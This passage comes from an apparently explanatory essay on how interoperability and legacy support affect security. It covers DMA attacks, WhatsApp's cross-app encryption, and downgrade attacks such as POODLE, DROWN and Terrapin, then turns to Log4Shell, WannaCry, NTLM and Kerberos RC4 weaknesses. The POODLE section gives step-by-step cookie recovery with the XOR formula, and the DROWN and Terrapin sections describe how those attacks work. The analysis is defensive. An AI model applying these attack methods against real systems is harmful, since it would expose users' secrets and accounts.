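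The main defence is an IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which blocks each device from all memory except what the operating system has allowed it to use. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) investigated how well operating systems used IOMMUs. Earlier attack devices had mostly tried to read memory they had no permission to use, which a working IOMMU stops. *Thunderclap* used a chip programmed to act like an ordinary network card, so the operating system loaded its usual driver and shared memory with it as it would with a real card.

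They found that Windows used the IOMMU only in limited cases. Linux and FreeBSD supported it, but many installations left it off. macOS turned it on by default. Even with the IOMMU on, the fake card found useful data in the memory the system shared with it. It could read network traffic before the computer encrypted it. On macOS and FreeBSD, it could change stored addresses that determined which code the system ran next, and so gain full control. On Linux, it could use an optional feature to mark its memory addresses as already translated, and the IOMMU then let its requests through. Some of these attacks took only seconds.

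An IOMMU usually grants access to memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes. A network card that needs to read a 1,500-byte packet may therefore also be able to read the other 2,596 bytes in the block, which can contain unrelated data. The operating system can prevent this by first copying the packet into a clean block, but copying takes time, and direct memory access was meant to avoid that work.

Vendors have since added defences. Windows gained Kernel DMA Protection in 2018 on computers whose firmware supports it. Linux began treating external Thunderbolt devices as untrusted in 2019, and later began copying small pieces of data into separate blocks of memory for those devices. Intel required Thunderbolt 4 computers to protect against these attacks. Apple's own processors put an IOMMU in front of each component that can access memory directly. Older computers may lack some of these protections,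 and every driver that shares memory with a device still has to treat the device's replies as hostile.

Thunderclap is good evidence for premise 2, because disabling the port stops the attack but also makes docks and fast drives that need the port unusable. It also shows how much a defence can achieve without disabling the port. The attacker needs someone to plug in the device, which makes a mass attack much harder than one over a network.

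### Encrypted messaging between rival services

Messaging is a hard test of premise 2 because users expect a service to keep their messages private as well as deliver them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, not the company that carries it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to let smaller services connect to it while maintaining this level of security.

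In *One Protocol to Rule Them All?*, Blessing and Anderson compare two ways to connect encrypted messaging services. All the services could adopt a common protocol, but many would have to redesign their systems. Or each service could keep its own protocol and build a bridge to every other one. The bridge would decrypt a message on the user's phone and encrypt it again in the other service's format, because doing this on a server would let the server's owner read the message. With five services, each would need four bridges, and the extra code could contain flaws.

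Meta's WhatsApp has made other services adapt to its system. Meta (2024) prefers them to use the Signal Protocol, WhatsApp's encryption method, but will accept another if its makers can show that it gives the same guarantees. The other services' apps must build messages in WhatsApp's format and normally connect directly to its servers. Each service must also sign a digital token to confirm each user's name.

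Even then, Meta says it cannot make the same promise it makes for chats within WhatsApp, because it controls only one of the two apps. The other app might store decrypted messages carelessly or send copies elsewhere. A dishonest recipient could always copy messages, but with interoperability, two careful and honest people can also lose their privacy because of one app's maker.

Encryption also depends on using the right key. When Alice writes to Bob, her app usually gets Bob's public key from a messaging service and uses it to encrypt the message. A dishonest service could supply its own key instead and read the message. Alice already has to trust her own service to supply the right key, and if Bob uses a different service, she may have to trust both. Blessing and Anderson discuss public, checkable records of keys, but these reveal a swap only after it has happened. They also do not show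 whether Bob's key changed because he bought a new phone or because someone took over his account.

WhatsApp already receives plenty of spam from its own users. According to Blessing and Anderson, it bans nearly 100 million accounts a year. Two small partner services are unlikely to add much spam, but interoperating with them could weaken WhatsApp's ability to catch offenders. It cannot read messages, so it relies on users' reports and on metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often.

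Meta wants other apps to connect directly to its servers, partly because WhatsApp loses technical clues that help it recognise spammers if another company puts its own server in between. That company's server would also see the metadata. User reports raise a similar difficulty. When someone reports a message on WhatsApp, the app also sends the company the previous five messages for context. If the offender uses another service, that service may need the report to act, and the person reporting would then be sharing part of a private conversation with a company they never chose.

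The system is small so far. In November 2025, Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) announced one-to-one chats with users of two services, BirdyChat and Haiket. In December 2026, Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2026) announced group chats, for which only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, was ready. People in Europe must turn the feature on, can turn it off again, and can choose who may add them to a group.

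Stan (2026) points out in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that the legal duties began in March 2024 and that Meta has still named only two partners, neither a major rival. Group chats also came later than planned. In *An Update on How We’re Building Safe and Secure Third-Party Chats* (2024), Meta had promised them for 2025 and calls for 2027. Still, Balsio told the German site appgefahren, for its article *WhatsApp öffnet Gruppenchats für Drittanbieter-Apps*, that about a third of its users' messages over six months went to WhatsApp contacts.

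Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, warned in an account from Columbia Engineering that connected services might keep only the features they had in common. If one app could encrypt group chats and another could not, connecting them would usually mean dropping the encryption. WhatsApp instead kept the encryption requirement and waited for partners to support groups. The main drawbacks so far have been delay and a lack of partners. This is encouraging for security, but with only two small partners, the system has not been tested much.

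Staying closed can also reduce security. iPhone users have long been able to exchange text messages with Android users over SMS, an old standard that has no end-to-end encryption. Landis and colleagues note that encrypting these messages would protect iPhone owners as well as the people they write to. A closed service can protect only the conversations inside it, and people who need to reach someone outside will use something else.

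### Standards, retrofits and monocultures

A shared standard can make interoperability safer because many experts examine the same design. Blessing and Anderson describe the Signal Protocol as the only open-source protocol of its kind used by billions of people. The Swiss app Threema used its own protocol instead, and other researchers traced several security problems to that protocol. Until recently, Threema's end-to-end encryption lacked forward secrecy, which stops someone who steals a key from reading older messages. A small service that must match Signal's guarantees to connect to WhatsApp may also become safer for its own users.

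New America's *We Don’t Have to Sacrifice Encryption to Achieve Messaging Interoperability* argues for a common standard, noting that email and the web grew out of protocols that people developed together. One candidate is Messaging Layer Security, which the Internet Engineering Task Force has since standardized. It specifies how groups exchange encrypted messages, but not how services should store and distribute users' keys. Moxie Marlinspike, one of Signal's creators, has objected that a protocol shared by many independent services changes more slowly than one under central control. This can delay security fixes if everyone has to agree before anyone can make them.

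Landis and colleagues also distinguish systems that interoperate from the start from those whose makers add it later. Makers who add it later, as WhatsApp did, have to preserve guarantees that depended on one company controlling everything. SMS was designed to work between phone companies from the beginning, but it still has no end-to-end encryption and a great deal of spam. Designers have to include security in the first version as well as interoperability, because every later change needs the cooperation of everyone who has already joined.

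*CyberInsecurity* (Geer et al., 2003) is the best-known argument against too much uniformity. It compares the world's dependence on Windows to a farm that grows a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Most computers shared the same flaws, so one attack could reach nearly all of them. To make it easier for people to use other systems, the paper proposed, among other measures, requiring Microsoft to offer its main products on rival platforms. It treated interoperability as part of the solution, because people who can exchange files with Windows users do not need to use Windows.

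Having several independent programs that follow a common standard can limit the reach of a programming error, but it gives little protection against a mistake in the standard. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug exposed servers that used certain versions of OpenSSL, popular encryption software. Microsoft's web server followed the same standard with different code and was not affected. In 2017, researchers described KRACK, an attack on a flaw in the Wi-Fi security standard itself, which affected products from nearly every maker.

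A hypothetical example illustrates the benefits and limits of diversity among messaging programs. Suppose each program has a 10% chance each year of containing a serious flaw that attackers find before anyone else does, and that flaws in different programs are independent.

| | One program for everyone | Four programs, each with a quarter of the users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some users are exposed | 10% | 34% |
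| Chance that all users are exposed | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average share of users exposed | 10% | 10% |

Using diverse programs makes it far less likely that every user will be compromised at once, but it gives an attacker who will accept any victim more chances to find one. It does not change the average user's risk. In practice the programs would not be fully independent, since programmers copy code and make similar mistakes.

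Those figures treat each person's risk separately. In a group chat with members on all four services, a flaw in any one program can expose the whole conversation, so the chance of exposure is 34% instead of 10%. Members cannot avoid this by choosing a better app for themselves, because they also depend on the apps the others chose.

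## Downgrade attacks: when an attacker chooses the old version

Premise 3 is that support for old programs, devices and protocols keeps weak parts within an attacker's reach. In a **downgrade attack**, an attacker makes two parties use an older or weaker mode than the best one they both support. Both machines may be fully up to date and may keep the old version only to work with others that still need it.

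Machines that support several versions of a protocol have to agree on one before they can encrypt anything, so they send their first messages unprotected. An attacker who runs a Wi-Fi hotspot, for example, can read, change or block them.

### A model with sets of versions

Two machines can communicate only with a protocol version that both support. If nobody interferes, they pick the strongest one they share, but an attacker who can freely tamper with the negotiation can make them pick the weakest.

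Suppose there are three versions, of which version 1 is broken and version 3 is the best.

| Browser supports | Server supports | Result without an attacker | Result with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | No connection | No connection |

In the second row, the attacker can no longer force version 1 because the browser's maker has removed it, even though the server's owner has done nothing. But as the last row shows, the browser also can't connect to a server that offers only version 1.

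Keeping an old version so that users can reach a few old servers can expose their connections to many newer ones. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 servers support only version 1, and 600 of the other 995 still accept it alongside newer versions. A browser that keeps version 1 can reach those 5 servers, but an attacker can then force it to use version 1 with the 600, where it would otherwise use something better. Usage figures don't show this exposure, because if people visit all the servers equally often, version 1 accounts for only 0.5% of connections when nobody is attacking. Server owners may likewise be keeping version 1 so that the last 0.5% of browsers can connect.

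In the model, nothing stops the attacker from tampering with the negotiation. Most real protocols include some check against this, but programmers can build a way around the check.

### POODLE: a fallback outside the protected handshake

TLS replaced an older protocol, SSL. By 2014, SSL 3.0 had been obsolete for about fifteen years, but many browsers and servers still supported it. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed how an attacker could force them to use SSL 3.0 and then steal secrets from the connection.

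TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two machines choose a version and create keys. At the end, they check that both saw the same messages, which should expose any change to the list of versions. But when a browser offered a new version, some faulty servers failed instead of replying with an older one. Browsers worked around this by retrying with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0.

An attacker only had to keep blocking connections until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. Each retry was a separate handshake, and in the last one the browser itself offered nothing newer than SSL 3.0, so the check passed.

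SSL 3.0 often encrypted data in blocks of 16 bytes and filled up the last block with padding. If the whole last block was padding, the receiver checked only its final byte, which had to be 15. The attack uses this to recover a login cookie, a short secret that a browser sends with each request to show that the user has signed in:

1. The victim opens a web page that the attacker controls. A script on the page makes the browser send requests to, say, the victim's bank, and the browser adds the cookie automatically. The script cannot read the cookie, but it can adjust the length of each request so that an unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of a block and the last block is all padding.
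2. On the network, the attacker replaces the last encrypted block with a copy of the block that ends in the unknown byte.
3. The server decrypts the copy as if it were padding. It usually rejects the request, but about once in 256 tries the final byte happens to come out as 15 and the server accepts it.
4. From that acceptance, the attacker can calculate the byte.

The calculation works because the receiver combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it, using XOR, an operation on bits that undoes itself when repeated. Let *c* be the final byte of the encrypted block just before the padding, and *p* the final byte of the encrypted block just before the cookie's original position. Then:

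cookie byte = 15 ⊕ *c* ⊕ *p*

The attacker can see both *c* and *p* on the network. If *c* is 162 and *p* is 198, the answer is 107, the code for the letter "k". The script then shifts the request by one position and starts on the next byte. At an average of 256 requests per byte, a 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096 requests (16 × 256), or roughly seven minutes at ten requests a second.

Turning off SSL 3.0 on either side stops the attack, as the model predicts. For anyone who still needed it, Möller and colleagues recommended a marker called TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV. A browser adds the marker whenever it retries with a lower version. A server that supports a higher version refuses the connection, because the retry should have been unnecessary. A server that supports only SSL 3.0 ignores the marker and connects as before. If both sides allow SSL 3.0, the marker gives no protection until both support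 it.

### DROWN: harm from a version that the victim never used

SSL 2.0 is older still, dating from 1995, and by 2016 most browsers could not use it. Some server operators left it on, especially for email, assuming that bad encryption was better than none. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that leaving it on could endanger people whose browsers used only modern TLS.

In one common form of TLS at the time, the browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the server's public RSA key and sent it over. Anyone who recovered that secret could read the connection. The attacker first recorded about 1,000 such connections and looked for one whose encrypted secret could be converted, with some arithmetic, into a valid SSL 2.0 message. The attacker then sent thousands of variations of that message to a server that still accepted SSL 2.0 and held the same RSA key.

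SSL 2.0 had a deliberately weak "export" mode with only 40 secret bits, few enough for an attacker to try every possibility and find the key the server had used for each reply. If a message was well formed, the server took the key from it and would use the same key if the message came again. If the message was malformed, the server substituted a new random key each time, as a defence against an earlier attack, from 1998. By sending messages twice, the attacker could tell which were well formed, and each well-formed one revealed a little more about the original secret.

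The attack took about 40,000 connections to the server and under eight hours on rented computers, and it cost $440. A faster version exploited a flaw in OpenSSL and took less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

Aviram and colleagues scanned the Internet in early 2016 and found that 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSL 2.0 directly, but 33% were open to the slower attack. The difference came from shared keys. A company might have turned off SSL 2.0 on its website but left it on in a mail server that used the same key. Among servers whose certificates browsers trusted, 10% supported SSL 2.0 and 22% were vulnerable.

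The version-set model does not account for DROWN. If the browser and the website both support only TLS 1.2, an attacker has no weaker version to choose. But DROWN attacks the key, so the relevant set includes every version accepted by any server that holds the key. The browser's maker cannot shrink that set, and the website's owner can do so only by finding every other machine with the same key or by replacing the key. Using a separate key for each version would have helped, although an attacker who can interfere with live connections could still misuse any certificate issued for the website's name.

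### Proving that an attacker cannot change the choice

POODLE was one of several downgrade attacks on TLS. The paper *no more downgrades* (Bhargavan, Leurent and colleagues) lists five between December 2014 and January 2016. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) aims to define what a protocol needs to prevent them.

Their definition starts from the mode the two machines would choose, given their settings, if nobody interfered. A mode includes the protocol version and the encryption methods. A protocol is downgrade secure, for a given range of settings, if the two machines can finish the handshake only in that mode, whatever an attacker does to their messages. The attacker may still be able to block the connection.

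Designers can easily protect the wrong part of the negotiation by having the server sign only its choice of method. Suppose a browser offers a strong and a weak method, and an attacker deletes the strong one from the offer. The server chooses the weak method and signs that choice. The browser accepts it because the signature is valid and the method is one it offered. The server also needs to sign the offer it received, so that the browser can detect the missing method.

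At the end of the handshake, TLS 1.0 to 1.2 checked the whole conversation using a code calculated from the newly created key. An attacker who had forced the use of a method weak enough to break could work out the key and forge the code. The server's signature did not depend on that key, but it did not cover most of the negotiated settings. In 2015, the Logjam attack exploited this by getting servers to create keys with 512-bit parameters instead of their usual, much stronger ones.

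TLS 1.3 makes the server sign the full exchange up to that point, including the browser's offer. An attacker can still try to force the whole connection back to TLS 1.2, which still has the older weaknesses. Bhargavan and colleagues helped the designers add a protection against this to a draft of the standard. In that draft, a server that uses an older version includes the highest version it supports in a random number that it sends to the browser. If an attacker has changed "TLS 1.3" to "TLS 1.2" in the offer, the browser sees TLS 1.3 in the number and stops. The attacker cannot edit the number, because the server signs it even in older versions, at least when they use Diffie-Hellman to create keys. The final standard, published in 2018, uses a fixed marker for the same purpose.

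Their theorem for TLS 1.3 shows that the attacker's chance of success is at most the sum of the chances that two sessions happen to use the same random number, that the attacker finds two different conversations with the same digital fingerprint, and that the attacker forges a signature. With random numbers of 24 bytes, the first chance is *n*²/2¹⁹³ for *n* sessions, or about 1 in 10³⁴ after a trillion sessions. They also showed that the version marker gives browsers the same protection when servers still support TLS 1.0 to 1.2.

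The theorem assumes that the attacker does not control the server's key, that the signature and fingerprint methods are strong, and that nobody uses one RSA key for both signing and encryption. The definition does not cover DROWN, because the browser and the server still end up in the mode they would have chosen without an attacker.

### Terrapin: new features on an old foundation

In the same analysis, Bhargavan and colleagues proved that SSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely, was downgrade secure when users log in with a cryptographic key, because both sides sign all the messages that determine the mode. Seven years later, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023) found in *Terrapin Attack* that an attacker could still remove messages from an SSH connection.

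Newer SSH software announces some optional features in a separate message just after encryption begins. Each side counts the messages it sends and receives to detect any that are missing. But SSH did not restart the count when encryption began, and it allowed harmless "ignore" messages before that point without including them in the signature.

Normally, the server's first encrypted message is number 3 and its second is number 4. If an attacker inserts one ignore message beforehand, the client counts one message too many and expects the first encrypted message to be number 4. The attacker then deletes message 3, which contains the list of features. Message 4 matches the client's count, so neither side detects the loss.

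The attacker cannot read the connection this way, but the client may no longer detect that the server supports some newer protections. One of these protections, added in OpenSSH 9.5, hides keystroke timing, which can reveal what someone is typing. The consequences were worse for AsyncSSH, a Python implementation whose own flaws let an attacker with an account on the same server log the victim into the attacker's session. In a scan of about 15 million SSH servers in October 2023, 71.6% supported an affected encryption mode and 63.2% preferred one.

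Terrapin does not fit premise 3 neatly, because the affected encryption modes were newer ones, added in 2012 and 2013, and the original mode resisted the attack. The fault lay in the old message count, which had caused no trouble until people built new modes and features on it. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) later examined whether the unaffected modes were secure. AES-GCM was secure against every kind of attacker the paper considered, because it uses its own counter, which an attacker cannot shift. Some variants of the original mode became vulnerable if the attacker knew or could choose part of what the user sent.

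SSH developers fixed the problem without cutting off old software. If both sides support the fix, they restart the message count when encryption begins and reject unexpected messages before that point. They announce their support in a part of the negotiation that SSH already signs, so an attacker cannot hide the announcement. Bäumer and colleagues had warned 33 software makers, and 28 of them had released the fix by February 2024. The fix does not help a client when it connects to a server that lacks it.

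### Fake phone masts and quantum computers

Mobile phones are also vulnerable to downgrade attacks. A 2G network checks the identity of each phone, but the phone does not check the identity of the network. Later generations check both. An attacker who uses a fake base station to get a phone to fall back to 2G can therefore pose as the phone's network and send it fraudulent texts.

Police have recently found such devices, often called SMS blasters, in cars. Help Net Security's *Canada’s first SMS blaster case leads to three arrests* (2026) reports the authorities' estimate that tens of thousands of phones connected to one in the Toronto area over several months. The authorities also counted more than 13 million disruptions in which phones could not reach a real mast, which could have blocked emergency calls. In London, an organiser of a similar scheme received a four-year sentence in June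 2026. According to Report Fraud's *Man jailed for role in “SMS Blaster” fraud operation*, the device let criminals bypass phone companies' filters for harmful links. Neither account mentions 2G, so the cases are better evidence of the harm from fake masts than of how often those masts rely on a downgrade.

CNews' *У злоумышленников изъяли имитацию базовой станции для рассылки мошеннических SMS* (2026) reports advice that Android users turn off 2G, and warns that this will not stop more advanced devices aimed at 4G and 5G. In the version-set model, removing a version from either side was enough, but here users have to turn 2G off on the phone because the attacker supplies the other side. A phone that accepts 2G can be vulnerable even in a country whose real 2G networks have all closed.

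The move to post-quantum encryption gives attackers a new opportunity for downgrades. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that most connections have long used to create keys. Newer software adds a method designed to resist such a computer, but falls back to the older method alone if the other side doesn't support the new one. An attacker can record a connection today and decrypt it years from now, so a forced fallback could do harm even before such a computer exists.

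In TLS 1.3, an attacker who deletes the new method from a browser's offer also invalidates the server's signature, so the handshake fails. The browser would lose this protection if it then retried without the new method, which is the mistake that made POODLE possible. Many servers still sign with older algorithms. These are enough to protect the choice of method today, because nobody can go back and forge a signature in a finished handshake. But an attacker with a suitable quantum computer could work out the server's signing key and impersonate the server.

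Many connections will use the older methods even without an attacker, because one side has not upgraded. Since version 10.1, released in October 2025, OpenSSH has warned users when a connection lacks post-quantum protection. The connection still works, and the user learns which servers need attention.

### Removing old modes or protecting the choice

Bhargavan and colleagues point out that negotiation has been important for security. When researchers broke parts of TLS, operators could turn off the weak methods and keep using the others. One response to downgrade attacks would be to give each protocol a single mode and no negotiation, but everyone would then have to switch at once if that mode were broken. Bhargavan and colleagues also note that when a protocol offers too little choice, programmers invent their own fallbacks, as browser makers did before POODLE.

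The practical decision is therefore between removing old modes and making sure an attacker cannot select them.

| Attack | Protecting the choice | Removing the old mode |
|---|---|---|
| POODLE | Works if both sides recognise the retry marker | Works if either side does it |
| DROWN | No effect, because the attacker leaves the choice alone | Works only if every server with the key does it |
| Fallback to 2G | Impossible within 2G, because the phone cannot check the network | Works if the phone's owner does it |

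Protecting the choice is less disruptive where it works. In the earlier example, the browser could keep using version 1 with the 5 servers that support nothing else, while its connections to the other 600 stayed on the best version they shared. This is nearly a counterexample to premise 4, since users of the old servers keep their compatibility and nobody else's connection becomes easier to downgrade. But connections to those 5 servers are still weak, and the other 600 still run the version 1 code, which an attacker can connect to directly and probe for flaws.

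The designers of TLS 1.3 combined the two approaches by protecting the negotiation and removing both RSA key exchange, which DROWN had exploited, and the weak parameters behind Logjam. Protecting the negotiation first can also make removal easier to plan. Once an attacker can no longer force connections onto version 1, the connections that still use it come from people who have nothing newer, and a browser maker can see how many removal would cut off.

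## Old code and old features: are they weaker, and why do they stay?

Attackers can often reach the old parts of a platform, as downgrade attacks show. The evidence is mixed on the other claim in Premise 3, that those parts are weak.

### Three cases where an old feature did harm

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log what they do. In July 2013 its developers added a feature that a user had asked for, according to MITRE's *Log4shell and endemic vulnerabilities in open source libraries* (2022). If a line of log text contained an address in a special format, the new feature would look it up through JNDI, a Java facility that can fetch data and code from other machines.

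Programs routinely log what strangers send them, such as the name typed in a failed login. An attacker could type a Log4j lookup address into a login box, and the server would contact the attacker's machine, fetch a program and run it. The flaw became public in December 2021 under the name Log4Shell, and Belgium's defence ministry was among the victims. Log4j was part of thousands of other software packages, according to CISA's *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary*, so many organisations had the lookup feature without having chosen it.

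springcloud-io's *log4j2 vulnerability* (2021) reports an explanation from Volkan Yazıcı, one of the maintainers. The team had wanted to remove the old feature but kept it for backward compatibility. Critics replied that the team should have removed it and let anyone who needed it maintain their own copy. Cloud Security Alliance's *How we ended up with #log4shell aka CVE-2021-44228* points to a milder option that developers also tend to resist, which is to leave a feature in but switch it off by default. Log4j's developers did this with JNDI within days of the disclosure, and removed lookups from log messages altogether. That protects only people who install the new version. A US government review board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, as The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report* recounts.

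SMBv1, the first version of the protocol that Windows computers use to share files and printers, dates from the 1980s. Microsoft had better versions from 2006 but kept SMBv1 for Windows XP and for office scanners, printers and storage devices that supported nothing else. In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread through a flaw in SMBv1 to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, and the National Audit Office estimated that the trusts cancelled over 19,000 appointments.

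The flaw was in code that converted lists of file attributes from the format used by OS/2, an operating system from the late 1980s. The code miscalculated the size of a list and wrote past the end of the memory set aside for it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Either installing the update or turning off SMBv1 would have stopped the worm from getting in this way. Since late 2017, Microsoft has left SMBv1 out of most new installations of Windows, though administrators can add it back.

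Windows networks also kept two old ways of proving a user's identity. In NTLM, which dates from 1993, a computer proves that it knows a hash of the password, a scrambled form that nobody can directly reverse. The hash is enough to log in, so a thief who copies it doesn't need the password. An attacker can also relay the login exchange to another server and log in there as the victim. Both attacks work even when NTLM is working as designed.

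Kerberos, which Microsoft adopted in Windows 2000, is better, but Microsoft gave it a mode based on the RC4 cipher that used the old NTLM hash as its key, so that companies could upgrade without making everyone choose a new password. Any user on such a network can request a ticket for a service, and Kerberos encrypts part of the ticket with a key made from that service's password. An attacker can then guess passwords offline until one fits the ticket. With RC4, turning a guess into a key takes one quick calculation, whereas the newer AES mode requires thousands. US Senator Ron Wyden wrote in 2025 that hackers had used this technique in the 2024 attack on the hospital chain Ascension that exposed the data of 5.6 million people.

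The people who still needed these parts were mostly running old servers and programs with no support for AES, or logging in where Kerberos could not reach its central server. Microsoft removed the oldest form of NTLM from new versions of Windows in 2024. It scheduled Kerberos to stop using RC4 by default in mid-2026, unless an administrator explicitly allows it. As of January 2026, it planned to provide replacements for the rest of NTLM in the difficult cases first, and to turn NTLM off by default only in the next major release of Windows Server.

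### Code that became safer with age

Famous disasters are a biased sample, because people rarely write about old code that works. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked whether software gets worse or better with age. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, across 15 releases and seven and a half years. They traced each reported vulnerability to the release that introduced it and measured how much code each release added.

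In the latest release, 61% of the lines were older than the study and had not changed during it. This old code accounted for 62% of the vulnerabilities reported over the whole period, roughly in proportion to its size. The rate at which people reported flaws in it fell over time, with strong statistical support, but the improvement was slow. The median vulnerability present at the start survived for at least another 2.6 years.

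Google has more recent evidence from Android. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 were errors that let a program read or write memory it should not. Google's programmers began writing more of their new code in languages that prevent such errors, and left most of the old code alone. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%.

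Vander Stoep and Rebert explain this with a model in which vulnerabilities decay exponentially. People find and fix a steady fraction of the remaining flaws each year, so most of the danger is in recent code. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure is based on vulnerability lifetimes from a study of open-source projects, and the higher one on lifetimes from Android and Chromium.

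Those two figures give a halving time. If density falls by a factor of *r* in five years, then:

halving time = 5 × ln 2 ÷ ln *r*

With *r* = 3.4 the answer is about 2.8 years, and with *r* = 7.4 it is about 1.7 years. The table applies both rates to code that starts with 1,000 flaws and changes only when someone fixes one.

| Age of the code | Flaws left, halving every 2.8 years | Flaws left, halving every 1.7 years |
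|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 294 | 135 |
| 10 years | 87 | 18 |
| 20 years | 7 | 0.3 |
| 27 years | 1 | 0.02 |

These figures support Google's advice to write new code in a safer language and leave the old code to mature. They also imply that replacing old code with new code in the same language may make software less secure for a few years.

Both studies, like the studies of browser features, count only the vulnerabilities that somebody found. OpenBSD and Android have people whose job is to look for vulnerabilities, so the halving times should not be applied to code without such people.

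### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities. The flaws Anthropic reported included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. They also included a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

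The OpenBSD flaw doesn't refute Ozment and Schechter, although it was present for most of the period they studied, in a system known for careful review. At the slower rate in the table, one flaw in a thousand would still be there after 27 years, and an operating system has enough code to contain a few flaws that old. A handful of very old bugs is therefore weak evidence of how many there are per line.

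The discoveries matter more for the halving time itself, which describes how fast people found flaws using the tools they had. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) collects some outside checks on Anthropic's claims. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, had ability comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models, though a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them.

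These checks support the claim that AI systems find real flaws in large numbers. They don't sort the flaws by age, so they can't show whether old code had more of them than the earlier studies suggested. Schneier expects defenders to benefit in the long run, but he also thinks that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it, and that many systems will never receive the fixes. If so, the same tools could shorten the halving time for Firefox and make an abandoned scanner much more dangerous. (Whether they favour open or closed source is a separate question.)

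### Errors get fixed, but assumptions stay

The case histories and the statistics conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of fault. Vander Stoep and Rebert counted coding errors, where a program does something its author did not intend. Log4j's lookup, NTLM and RC4 worked as intended, but their designers had assumed that log text was harmless, that nobody could copy a hash from a computer's memory, or that guessing passwords would stay slow.

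A programmer can usually fix a coding error without breaking other products. After Microsoft corrected the size calculation in SMBv1, old scanners kept working. An outdated assumption is harder to fix because other people's products rely on it. If Microsoft changed NTLM so that a stolen hash was useless, every machine that logs in with a hash would have to change too.

Code can also become less secure without changing, because the assumptions behind it can weaken. A computer today can try far more passwords per second than one from 2000, so the RC4 mode of Kerberos has become easier to attack every year, and no amount of careful code review would have prevented that.

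WannaCry is a mixed case. The worm exploited a coding error that Microsoft had already fixed, but the error did so much damage because SMBv1 was running on machines that didn't need it and their owners had not installed the update. This is a reason to remove unused parts even when all their known errors are fixed. Premise 3 still needs narrowing, because old code that people maintain and check tends to be safer per line than new code. The premise holds much better for outdated designs and unmaintained code.

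### Who pays for an old part

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, explains how so many weak designs got into successful platforms. Users want the platform with the most programs, and programmers want the one with the most users, so a small early lead can turn into control of the market. A company in that race has good reason to release its product early and improve it later.

The company also has to attract developers, and security makes their work harder because their programs must request permissions and handle refusals. An early vendor can attract developers by leaving out such checks or by choosing security measures that put the burden on users. Once it has won the market, it is freer to add protection, and may design that protection to make leaving the platform harder.

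Much of the harm from weak security also falls on others. Anderson remarks that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software for their own computer, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop that computer from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, a company that leaves SMBv1 on to avoid buying a new scanner may help a worm spread to other companies.

This account fits Windows better than Log4j, whose maintainers were largely unpaid and were not trying to win a market. The review board suggested that the maintainers might not have introduced the flaw in 2013 if they had known more about security. README's *‘Once-in-a-generation’ Log4j vulnerability could linger for a decade* quotes an objection from Fischer of Tidelift, a company with an interest in paying open-source maintainers. He thought the maintainers had lacked time and money, not knowledge. Either way,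 the companies that relied on Log4j did not pay enough to make it safer.

By the time a vendor wants to tighten security, its platform has an installed base of programs, devices and users that depend on it as it is. Suppose an old protocol exposes a million people to an expected loss of 20 cents a year each, and removing it would force ten companies to spend $5,000 each on new equipment. Removing it would save $200,000 a year for a one-time cost of $50,000. But all ten companies will complain to the vendor, while hardly any of the million people will, because each has only 20 cents a year at stake. A vendor that listens to its customers may therefore keep the protocol, even though removing it would be better overall.

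### How browsers removed XSLT

XSLT, which browsers spent 2026 removing, shows how much work it takes to remove an old feature even when few people use it. It is a language for turning XML, a format for structured data, into a readable page. Browsers support version 1.0, from 1999, and never adopted the later versions. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) presents Google's formal case for dropping it. Chrome handled XSLT with libxslt, an old library written in C, and any website could send it input. Nobody maintained libxslt for about six months of 2025.

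Chrome normally removes a feature only when it appears in fewer than about 0.001% of page loads. Freed reported that the main XSLT function appeared in around 0.05%, fifty times that level, while Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* gives about 0.02%. He argued that the risk to all of Chrome's users outweighed the harm that removal would do to a few, and he acknowledged that most developers who commented publicly opposed it.

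He also estimated that about 75% of the affected sites showed no visible damage with XSLT off. A polyfill, which is code that a site adds to supply a function the browser lacks, repaired 82% of the rest, leaving 4.5% of the affected sites broken. If those sites had typical traffic, the lasting damage would be 4.5% of 0.05% of page loads, or about one in 44,000. That is roughly twice Chrome's usual limit, even if every owner of a broken site adds the polyfill.

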